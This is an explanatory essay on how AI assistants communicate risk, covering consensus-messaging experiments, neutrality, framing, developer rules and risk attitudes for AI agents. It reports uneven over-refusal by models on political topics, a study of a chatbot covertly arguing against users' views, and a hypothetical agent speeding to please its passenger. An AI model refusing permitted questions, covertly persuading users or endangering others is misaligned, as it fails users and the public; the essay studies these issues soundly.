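An assistant could follow expert consensus perfectly without changing anyone's mind. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, who initially estimated, on average, that 85 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Some then read that the true figure is 97 per cent.

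The message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who read it would give a higher estimate than about 68 per cent of those who hadn't. People's own beliefs changed far less, by 0.06 standard deviations for the belief that the climate is changing and 0.10 for the belief that humans are the main cause. Worry rose by about 0.05, and support for public action hardly changed (0.02). Adding that 88 per cent of experts call climate change a crisis made no further difference to any of these attitudes.

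The message increased perceived consensus in all 27 countries, and its small effects on beliefs varied little from country to country. It didn't backfire among people who distrusted climate scientists or were on the political right, who corrected their estimates more than others did because they had started further from the truth. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give the same factual answer everywhere, although the samples came from social media and 68 per cent of participants had a university degree.

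A consensus message can have more effect when people are about to make a decision. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021 and found that 89 per cent trusted the approved vaccines. Members of the public most commonly guessed 50 per cent. In March the researchers showed the doctors' answers to half of a broadly representative group of 2,101 adults, and they tracked both halves until November.

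Once every adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the survey were 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points more likely to have had one, depending on the statistical method. About 70 to 75 per cent of the half who had not seen it were vaccinated, so the message reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about a seventh. The difference lasted until the study ended, nearly nine months after the message. The effect seems to have come from people who had underestimated doctors' trust and had not planned to be vaccinated, but the evidence for this is weaker. Checks against a separate survey and official certificates suggest that people reported their vaccinations truthfully.

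Results from neighbouring Poland are less encouraging. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) found that Poles who thought more scientists considered the COVID-19 vaccines safe were much more likely to believe that the vaccines worked (a correlation of 0.69). But in two experiments, telling people about the consensus changed their view of what scientists thought without significantly changing their vaccination attitudes or intentions. One likely reason is that the Polish experiments began in December 2021, when vaccines had been freely available for months and most people had made up their minds, while the Czech message came before most participants could get a dose. The Polish experiments could also have missed an effect as small as the Czech one.

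These experiments tested single messages, whereas an assistant in conversation can also explain why the experts agree. The explanation matters because a large majority can look like stronger evidence than it is. When the Czech doctors answered the survey, the vaccines had been in use for less than two months, so most of the doctors were presumably relying on the same few trials and the same European regulator. An assistant could truthfully tell a hesitant Czech that nine in ten doctors trusted the vaccine, but it should also describe the trials, because they are the main reason the doctors' opinion was worth following.

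## Can it stay neutral?

Neutrality can take three forms. An assistant can decline to answer, present both sides, or describe the evidence and leave the decision to the user, as it might when telling a hesitant Czech about the vaccine trials. Each form protects users from something but has a different drawback for a person who has to decide.

There is a good reason for some kind of neutrality. Balog-Way and colleagues describe three goals that risk communication can have: sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour. Trying to change behaviour requires knowing the best course of action. Officials who order an evacuation before a hurricane usually know what is best, but an assistant doesn't know what is best for Anna and Ben if it has no idea how much each would save in rent.

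### Declining to answer

A refusal can influence a decision, even though it can't give anyone a false figure and it keeps the developer's opinions out of the conversation. A parent who asks whether to vaccinate a child this week and gets no answer may well wait, so the refusal can have the same effect as advice to delay. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar point about politics, describing refusal to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Refusing to discuss nuclear power, for example, would favour keeping reactors in France and doing without them in Germany, because those are the countries' existing policies.

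Refusals are also hard to apply evenly. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) found that Claude Opus 4 refused 83 per cent of the time on gun control but 38 per cent on legal abortion.

A milder form of refusal is to offer a related fact instead of an answer. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to eat rice that contains 150 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram. An assistant that quoted a legal limit to avoid the question would still imply an answer by its choice of country, because Japan's limit for ordinary food is 100 becquerels per kilogram and the American one is 1,200. The user would not learn from either limit that eating 60 kilograms of this rice in a year would add only about 5 per cent to a typical person's natural radiation dose.

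### Giving both sides equal space

Giving each side equal space keeps an assistant from dismissing unpopular views, and it can show undecided users arguments they had missed. It works fairly well on whether Germany should build nuclear reactors, because informed people disagree and both sides have good arguments. It is misleading when nearly all the evidence is on one side, a problem known as false balance.

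Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles. Some read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, some read only one side, and the rest read about something else. Readers of the balanced version were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. Believing that experts were divided seems to have made them less certain. In a similar experiment with 320 students, those who read a balanced article were also less inclined to vaccinate their future children.

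According to the Open University's *MMR and the media*, British journalists tried to cover both sides during the scare over the MMR vaccine, which created the misleading impression that the evidence was equally strong on both sides.

Adding a sentence about the expert consensus may not be enough to prevent this. Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements, and also gave some participants one comment from each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between issues on which the economists nearly all agreed and issues on which they were split, even though they had the exact numbers.

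### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral about politics. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view is still a political view. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether a system is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. On the technical side, training text and human raters have biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

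These arguments rule out neutrality about everything, but an assistant needs much less than that. A football referee can be neutral between the teams while being committed to the rules. Similarly, an assistant committed to tolerance and evidence can be neutral between someone who would accept a reactor's risk and someone who would not. The point about moderate views is a reason not to present a compromise as neutral, but it isn't an argument against withholding a verdict. Researchers can test for neutrality without knowing a developer's intentions by reversing the sides in a question and comparing the answers. The argument about doing nothing is harder to answer, because silence can help one side whatever the developer intended.

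Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they accept that perfect neutrality is the wrong test. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, an assistant can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. A developer can make a whole system treat all users alike, have it mirror each user's views, or publish its known biases. A market with many systems that have different biases could also give people a choice.

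Mirroring would turn accommodation into a kind of neutrality. That is defensible for values, but it would give believers and sceptics different accident rates for the same reactor. Treating all users alike avoids this, and Fisher and colleagues express it as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system's answer to question *x*, and K and L are what it knows about two different users. For hazards this is too strict, because a Norwegian and a resident of the Amazon need different advice about yellow fever. A better rule would apply only to the risk estimate, E, and would hold local conditions, *c*, fixed:

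E(x | K, c) = E(x | L, c)

Two people facing the same conditions would then get the same estimate, whatever their language, nationality or politics, but the rest of the answer could still depend on what each person cares about.

Fisher and colleagues also checked how often four models used each approach. On questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69 per cent of the time and avoided the question 17 per cent of the time. The models are old, and another model classified the answers, agreeing with human judges about three quarters of the time. Still, the result suggests that models in the habit of giving balanced answers can also do so on questions that don't call for balance.

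### Facts without a verdict

Suppose a user in Japan asks whether nuclear power is worth the risk for their country. An assistant that gives facts without a verdict might answer like this:

> Nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, or about 0.6 on a much higher estimate of the deaths from Chernobyl. Wind and solar power are about as safe. In Europe, gas causes about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour and coal about 25, mostly through air pollution. In Japan, earthquakes and tsunamis threaten some nuclear plants, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima forced about 160,000 people from their homes. But coal and gas still supply most of Japan's electricity, so running fewer reactors would probably mean burning more of both. Whether the risk is worth it depends on how you weigh a small chance of a disaster against steady harm from air pollution, and on what you think is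 fair to people who live near the plants. The more you value cleaner air over preventing another evacuation, the stronger the case for more reactors, at least while the alternative is coal or gas.

A user in France would get the same first paragraph and nearly the same third. The second would explain that strong earthquakes are rare there and that reactors already supply about two thirds of the electricity, so a new reactor would mostly replace an old one or compete with wind and solar power. It would also mention what the planned reactors may cost and how long they will take to build.

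The main drawback of this kind of answer is that users have to combine facts and priorities themselves, and some people want a recommendation because they find that hard. The last two sentences of the Japanese answer make this easier by explaining what follows from each priority. When nearly every priority leads to the same choice, as with giving a healthy one-year-old the MMR vaccine on time, the assistant may as well state the conclusion.

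### Where a stance still gets in

The answer for Japan contains no recommendation, but its author still had to choose which true statements to include and how to word them. Another selection could change the reader's impression.

For example, the answer begins with deaths per unit of electricity, a measure that favours nuclear power. Nuclear power looks far worse than wind or gas when judged by how many people a single accident has driven from their homes. Slovic (1999) gives an older example in *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science*. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per miner. A government that needs coal might reasonably use deaths per ton, and a miner might reasonably use deaths per miner.

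The comparison with coal also favors nuclear power, while a comparison with wind would make a possible evacuation look like an unnecessary risk. Risk communicators have long disagreed about which comparisons are fair. In a 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic ranked comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. They recommended comparing a plant's emissions with a legal standard or with the plant's past emissions, and warned against comparing them with unrelated risks such as driving. But when Roth and colleagues (1990) asked four groups to rate 14 examples from the manual, the ratings did not correlate with the manual's predictions. An assistant might therefore do better to ask the user what they think would replace a reactor than to guess which comparison will seem fair.

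Even the order of the facts can change how people judge a treatment. Bergus, Levin and Elstein (2002) gave patients information about taking aspirin to prevent strokes. Patients who read about the risks last judged the treatment less favourably than those who read about the benefits last, though order made no difference for a much riskier operation. Ubel and colleagues (2010) found an order effect in a guide to a drug for preventing breast cancer, but it disappeared when women read about competing treatments at the same time. That is a reason to present the alternatives together instead of describing one in full before mentioning the others.

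The best-documented effect comes from choosing between relative and absolute numbers. In 1995 British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) explain that the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year. Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies of statistical formats and found that people consider the same risk reduction larger and more persuasive when they read it as a relative figure.

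The two versions in each row of this table are mathematically equivalent. The first row uses a World Health Organization estimate for girls exposed as infants in the most contaminated area near Fukushima, and the others use rough calculations from the section on nuclear power.

| Sounds smaller | Sounds larger |
|---|---|
| The lifetime risk of thyroid cancer rises from 0.75% to 1.25% | The lifetime risk of thyroid cancer rises by 67% |
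| Each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that forces a mass evacuation | With 400 reactors, the world can expect such an accident every 25 years |
| Each of 500 million people has an extra 1 in 40,000 chance of dying of cancer | 12,500 people will die |

An assistant can reduce the slant by giving absolute numbers and using the same denominator for every option. It can also choose the measure that fits the decision. Ben needs to know his own yearly risk if he rents the flat, while a voter needs to know how many accidents and deaths a national programme would cause. The assistant still has to use some judgment, because many decisions have several relevant measures and researchers' views about which mistakes would be worse can affect their estimates.

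### What the written rules require

Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant answering a factual question should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance, unless fundamental human rights are at issue. An assistant that followed these rules would say that approved GM food is safe to eat, but wouldn't say whether Japan should build reactors.

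The same edition has a rule for topics with several perspectives that is harder to apply. Under this rule, the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidential support. In Italy, where most people think GM food is unsafe, acceptance and evidence would favor different answers. The rule about factual questions suggests that the evidence should take priority.

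OpenAI published a reorganised edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces guidance based on five values, including honesty and support for human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Objectivity is still the default. According to a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it has guessed what they prefer. So if a user sounds anxious about reactors but hasn't asked for an anti-nuclear view, the model shouldn't give one.

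Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also mentions a new default about following relevant social norms. Following a norm about how bluntly to discuss death would change only the tone of an answer, but following a norm of distrusting GM food would change its content and conflict with the demand for objectivity.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but this applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The constitution also counts it as deception if Claude deliberately creates a false impression through selective framing, which is relevant to how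 Claude chooses the numbers it presents. These rules come close to separating the risk estimate from the risk evaluation, but Claude must still judge whether the evidence is ambiguous, as it is on the harm from very low doses of radiation but not on whether vaccines cause autism.

Both companies test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test for signs of bias, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage depends on the choice to count all answers, most of which had nothing to do with politics.

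Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing political sides, and checks whether the model helps both equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The method suits a question such as whether to build reactors. If testers applied it to the claim that vaccines cause autism, a model could get a perfect score by treating the claim and its rebuttal as equally credible. Both tests also concentrate on American politics, so a good result is weak evidence of how a model discusses GM maize with a Mexican user.

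In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful on factual matters and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

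On nuclear power, these principles would allow much the same answer as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. But the order doesn't specify who decides what is true when an agency disagrees with the research. A model that told a federal employee that vaccines do not cause autism would be truthful but would contradict the CDC's website. A developer that wanted to keep the contract might have its model describe the question as uncertain.

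China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values", avoid false and harmful information, and take steps to make their answers accurate. A 2024 technical document on how to meet the rules asks developers to test their models with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and at most 5 per cent of the second.

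These rules could place conflicting demands on a developer when a risk has become political. In August 2023, China banned Japanese seafood because Japan had begun releasing treated water from Fukushima into the sea. A month earlier, the International Atomic Energy Agency had concluded that the release would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. A Chinese assistant that repeated this conclusion would be reporting the best available assessment, but its developer might consider it safer for the assistant to give the government's position or not answer.

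Models don't always follow their written rules. In OpenAI's tests across the whole Model Spec, GPT-4o followed it 72 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

### How much does a slant matter?

If an assistant can't remove every trace of a stance, it matters how much the remaining slant changes people's minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary one and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

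The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that chatbots can't force anyone to have.

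This is reassuring about an assistant that slips an occasional pro-nuclear remark into other conversations, but less so about hazards that people ask about directly. Economic policy probably didn't come up often while participants were using the chatbot for other things, whereas a parent who asks about a vaccine will read an answer devoted to it. The effect of slanted advice could then be larger than 1 point, even if the assistant never openly tries to persuade. Many people also have no settled opinion on GM food, which may make them easier to influence than people with a view on the economy. If a single assistant advised ten million users, even a 1-point effect would move about 100,000 people in the same direction.

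Other research also finds a large gap between how much AI can persuade people in experiments and how much it has done so elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI models against elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that the models moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, but finds no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies.

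Requiring accuracy removes some of the danger. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. A similar instruction would stop an assistant from inventing deaths from Chernobyl, but the assistant might still say that a girl's cancer risk rose by 67 per cent without mentioning that it started at 0.75 per cent.

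Openness can help with the bias that remains when an assistant's statements are accurate. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's biases, but they acknowledge that a bias can influence people who know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues. A simple label had little effect. The chatbot became less persuasive on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, when a notice before the conversation revealed its aim to persuade and its exact instructions. An assistant that only tries to inform has no such instructions to reveal, but it can be equally specific about its choices. It could tell the user in Japan that it compared energy sources by deaths, and that nuclear power would look worse if it compared them by the number of people evacuated.

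## When the facts are agreed, whose willingness to take risks should count?

An assistant can report every number fairly and still not settle what the user should do. Suppose a tablet prevents an infection that doesn't spread from person to person. Everyone who takes the tablet is ill for one day. Of those who don't take it, 1 in 100 catches the infection and is ill for 80 days, while the rest stay well. Everybody recovers fully.

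Skipping the tablet means 0.8 days of illness on average (0.01 × 80), and taking it means one day. Someone who cares only about the average should skip it. Many people would take it anyway to rule out the 80 days, even if they accept the odds and think the eightieth day of an illness is no worse than the first. They differ from the people who skip it only in their attitude to risk.

### How much weight the worse outcome gets

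The utility functions that researchers fit to language models explain caution by giving each extra euro a little less value. That explanation fails here, because every day of illness counts the same. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that measures caution separately from value, called risk-weighted expected utility. For a choice with two possible outcomes, the formula is

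value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. You are certain to get at least the worse outcome, and the formula adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r(p)* that depends on your attitude. If *r(p)* = *p*, the result is the ordinary average. If *r(p)* = *p*², an improvement that isn't certain counts for less than its probability.

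If each day of illness counts as −1, skipping the tablet is worth −80 + 0.99² × 80, or about −1.59, to a person with *r(p)* = *p*². That is worse than one certain day of illness, so this person takes the tablet. Someone who enjoys risk might have *r(p)* = √*p*, which makes skipping the tablet worth about −0.40.

Squaring the probability amounts to imagining that you face the gamble twice and must keep the worse result. This nearly doubles the weight of a rare harm, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent.

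Expected utility theory, which requires *r(p)* = *p*, is still the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The entry lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory. Buchak's main example is a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

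If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain million implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). The other preference implies the reverse, so no utility function can fit both. Buchak's theory allows both, for example if $5 million is twice as good as $1 million and *r(p)* = *p*². The certain million is then worth 1 and the gamble against it 0.99, while the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.012 and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02. Defenders of expected utility can reply that common preferences may be mistakes. But if Buchak is right that such caution is reasonable, an assistant can't correct it as it would correct a wrong probability.

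### One user and a million users

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes the "moral proxy problem". When a machine decides for people, it may be unclear whether it should choose as an individual user would, or as a designer or regulator who controls the choices of many such machines would.

If a million people skip the tablet, about 10,000 catch the infection, and together they are ill for about 800,000 days. If everyone takes the tablet, the total is 1,000,000 days. The standard deviation of the total for skipping is 80 × √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 8,000 days. The difference of 200,000 days is about 25 standard deviations, so skipping is practically certain to give the lower total.

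The designer can prefer this without being bolder than the users. A designer who applies *r(p)* = *p*² to the total would value it at about −804,500 days, still much better than −1,000,000. The risk that worries each user almost disappears from this calculation, but a user who catches the infection is just as ill even though 990,000 other people stayed well.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 independent emergencies, always taking the chance saves 150 people on average, and the probability of saving fewer than the 100 people the safe option would save is below 0.5 per cent. She argues that always choosing the safe option would be unreasonable from the designer's position.

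Users sometimes have their own reasons to accept a common rule. For example, if self-driving cars coordinate to prevent traffic jams, everyone arrives sooner. But other people's decisions about the tablet don't change a user's own odds, so a cautious user has no such reason to skip it. All million users could prefer the tablet for themselves even though the total would almost certainly be lower if they all skipped it. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), also by Thoma, cites several proofs that respecting preferences everyone shares can conflict with choosing what is sure to turn out better.

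The total also leaves out who bears the harm. For every person who is ill for 80 days because nobody took the tablet, 100 people avoid one day each. A designer who adds up the days will approve of skipping the tablet, but one who thinks it unfair to put so much illness on one person may not. At this scale, the question about risk is largely about how to distribute harm. In a 2026 talk, Buchak argued that making a risky choice for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among many.

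Insurance would remove most of the conflict if the loss were money. A million people who each faced a 1 per cent chance of losing €80 could each pay 80 cents into a fund, plus a little to run it, and the fund would repay anyone who lost the €80. Such a fund could also replace wages lost to illness, but the people who fell ill would still have to bear the illness.

### When the harms are not independent

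The designer's confidence depends on one person's infection having no connection with another's. Suppose instead that the infection is common in some years and rare in others. Each person's average risk can still be 1 per cent, but the total varies much more:

standard deviation = 80 × √(n × 0.01 × 0.99 × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Here *n* is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's results.

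| If a million people skip the tablet | Average total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent infections (ρ = 0) | 800,000 days | 8,000 days |
| Slightly connected infections (ρ = 0.01) | 800,000 days | 800,000 days |
| Everyone or nobody infected (ρ = 1) | 800,000 days | 8,000,000 days |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between users' illnesses makes the standard deviation of the total days of illness as large as the average. If either everyone falls ill or nobody does, the designer faces the user's gamble with stakes a million times larger: a 1 per cent chance of 80 million days of illness. A designer with *r(p)* = *p*² would then recommend the tablet. Nuclear accidents are closer to this case, because one release of radiation endangers a whole town at once.

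Errors in an assistant's estimates can have a similar effect even if the harms are independent. On average, skipping the tablet is better only if the chance of infection is below 1.25 per cent (1 ÷ 80). If the assistant estimates 1 per cent and the true chance is 2 per cent, a million people who skip the tablet on its advice will be ill for a total of about 1.6 million days. A million people who relied on many different doctors would probably not all get the same wrong figure. The possibility of a shared error is a reason for a designer to be less confident in the total, and for an assistant to tell users how uncertain its estimate is.

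### Copying the user or offering a choice

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two ways to design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A proxy agent copies its user's risk attitude as closely as possible. An off-the-shelf tool has a fixed risk attitude that its developer discloses, and users choose from a small range of such tools. OpenAI funded the work.

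Pension savers already make the latter kind of choice. In an example from the investment firm Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. An aggressive one would have returned 10.0 per cent a year, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent. Savers can see roughly what each attitude to risk would mean for their money, but the firm limits their choice by offering no portfolio made up entirely of stocks.

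Whether it matters that an agent copies people's caution depends partly on why they are cautious. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles your retirement savings and wins. You have lost nothing you value if you were cautious only to make sure you had enough money, but the gamble still took something from you if you also value not having your savings at risk. Thoma adds that even a cautious person may want a bolder representative, much as a shy person may want an outspoken lawyer. An agent would have to ask separately how bold the person wants it to be.

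Copying the user's attitude to risk also requires a reliable way to measure it. Economists often ask people to choose between imaginary lotteries, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on those choices. Holt and Laury (2002) found that people were more cautious when they played for real money, especially large amounts. In a later review, Holt and Laury (2014) reported that even the ranking of people from boldest to most cautious changed with the method.

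Records of what people have done are better evidence, though a record of someone's trades may not show which alternatives they considered. Asking people directly also gives a fairly reliable picture of their general attitude to risk, as Dohmen and colleagues found when they had about 22,000 Germans rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. But people's answers about separate areas, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5, so an agent that learned a user's attitude from their investments could easily misjudge what they want from a doctor.

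Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with the blunt question and sorting users into five groups. When booking travel, an agent might have the most cautious group arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest group one hour before. The agent could then adjust to a user's behaviour in one area without carrying the change over to other areas. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this to work better than learning each user's attitude from scratch, but they call for more research.

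The 0-to-10 scale has the same response-style problem as international surveys of worry, so an agent used worldwide could misjudge whole populations if it took a "7" literally. Guessing from group averages would not solve this. Women are more cautious than men on average, but an agent that treated every woman as cautious would be stereotyping, as would one that judged a person's caution by nationality.

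The model also has to apply the risk attitude correctly. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever their attitude to risk, so telling a model to adopt a different attitude should not change its bid. Without such instructions, models bid 2.67 too little on average. Telling them to be risk-averse increased the error to 4.71, and telling Claude to seek risk made it bid 8.40 too much.

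A research overview, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), adds that models follow assigned preferences less consistently when those preferences are uncommon. If users could set their own risk tolerance, the assistant might therefore match the preferences of unusually bold or cautious users least well, even though they have the most to gain from the setting.

### When the assistant doesn't know the user's attitude

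In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak proposed that when you choose for someone else, you should use their risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In one of her examples, a carpool driver discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to get the belts repaired and arrive late.

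Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts losses but neglects missed opportunities. A saver whose adviser was too cautious can fairly complain about a poorer retirement. Hecht goes further in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (2021), arguing that choosing a riskier option for someone else can be permissible even if it is worse on average. She finds this easiest to justify when every option is bad. For example, a patient whose standard treatment offers only a few painful months might want a small chance of a cure.

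Buchak's rule is also easy to confuse with avoiding anything new or medical. In the tablet example, the cautious choice is to take the medicine, and for a healthy child it is to have the MMR vaccine. An assistant that warns users whenever it mentions a medicine could therefore push them towards the option that could turn out worse.

In a conversation, an assistant rarely needs to choose a default attitude to risk. It could tell the user that skipping the tablet means less illness on average, but that taking it makes sense if ruling out a long illness matters more to them. It could also ask how 80 days of illness would affect them. A self-employed builder without sick pay might lose the business, so a long illness could be far more than 80 times as bad as a single day. The builder would then have good reason to take the tablet even with no aversion to risk itself.

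### Risks to other people

The user's attitude to risk should decide the matter when only the user bears the risk. If the infection were contagious, the user's willingness to gamble would no longer be enough, because other people could fall ill without having agreed to the gamble. Suppose each infected person passed it to one unprotected neighbour, who would also be ill for 80 days. Skipping the tablet would then cause an average of 0.8 days of illness for the user and another 0.8 for the neighbour, so even a risk-neutral calculation would favour taking it.

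Someone can also be cautious about one thing and reckless about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger hates being late. The car calculates that the surest way to arrive on time is to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Doing so would match the passenger's caution about lateness but endanger everyone else on the road.

It is harder to say whose attitude should replace the user's. If everyone at risk had a veto, the most cautious person would decide for everyone, which would rule out even driving. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* mentions Scharding's (2021) proposal that a public risk is justifiable if a person with the population's average attitude would accept it. But an average can give little weight to a small group that bears most of the danger, such as the people living beside a reactor. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003), quoted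 by Clatterbuck and colleagues, offers a stricter test. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Countries already settle many of these questions through speed limits, safety standards and vaccination rules, and national self-determination gives them good grounds to set their own. An assistant acting for a user should follow these rules even if the user would accept more danger. Where no rule exists, it can at least mention the people who would share the risk, as it should when a parent wants to delay a measles vaccine.

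### Advice and action

Users can reject advice, so an assistant can describe what a cautious person and a bold one would each do. But an agent that books a flight has to choose a connection, and that choice always reflects some attitude to the risk of missing the plane. So Thoma's problem is more pressing for agents than for assistants that only answer questions.

Asking for approval helps only if the user has the time and information to judge. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the car alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet prosecutors charged only her. An agent that gives a user a few seconds to approve a complicated investment would similarly shift responsibility to the user. Thoma adds that it seems unfair to blame users for choices that make sense only from the designer's position,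 or to blame designers for the total harm that results when their agents copy users' caution.

The designer's reasoning sometimes also applies within one user's life. Many people would refuse an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750. But someone who took 100 such bets would gain $12,500 on average, with only about a 7 per cent chance of losing money overall. An agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a year can therefore be nearly risk-neutral about each of them, even for a cautious user who can afford the occasional loss. This reasoning doesn't extend to a retirement fund or a serious operation, because few people make enough of those decisions for the results to average out.

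### The same attitude for a billion people

Sun and colleagues warn that the stable risk attitudes they found in some models may diverge from people's own. But even a default that matched the average person would suit many users badly. If only 5 per cent of a billion users were far bolder or more cautious than average, that would be 50 million people. Either choice about the tablet would also do harm on this scale. If a billion people took it, they would be ill for about 200 million more days in total than if they all skipped it, but skipping it would leave about 10 million of them ill for 80 days each.

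Giving everyone the same cautious advice can also create danger. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. Only a few thousand people fitted that description, but well over 100,000 left the area. If an assistant told everyone within 80 kilometres of a damaged reactor to drive away, their cars could block the roads for people living beside it. An assistant that advises all of them has to consider what happens if they all follow its advice, even if that advice looks sensible for each person.

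Making all agents bold causes different problems. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that many risk-seeking agents could drive up prices in a market and force cautious people to take more risk than they want. They compare this with Chicago's traffic, which sometimes moves 20 miles an hour over the speed limit, making it dangerous for a careful driver to go much slower.

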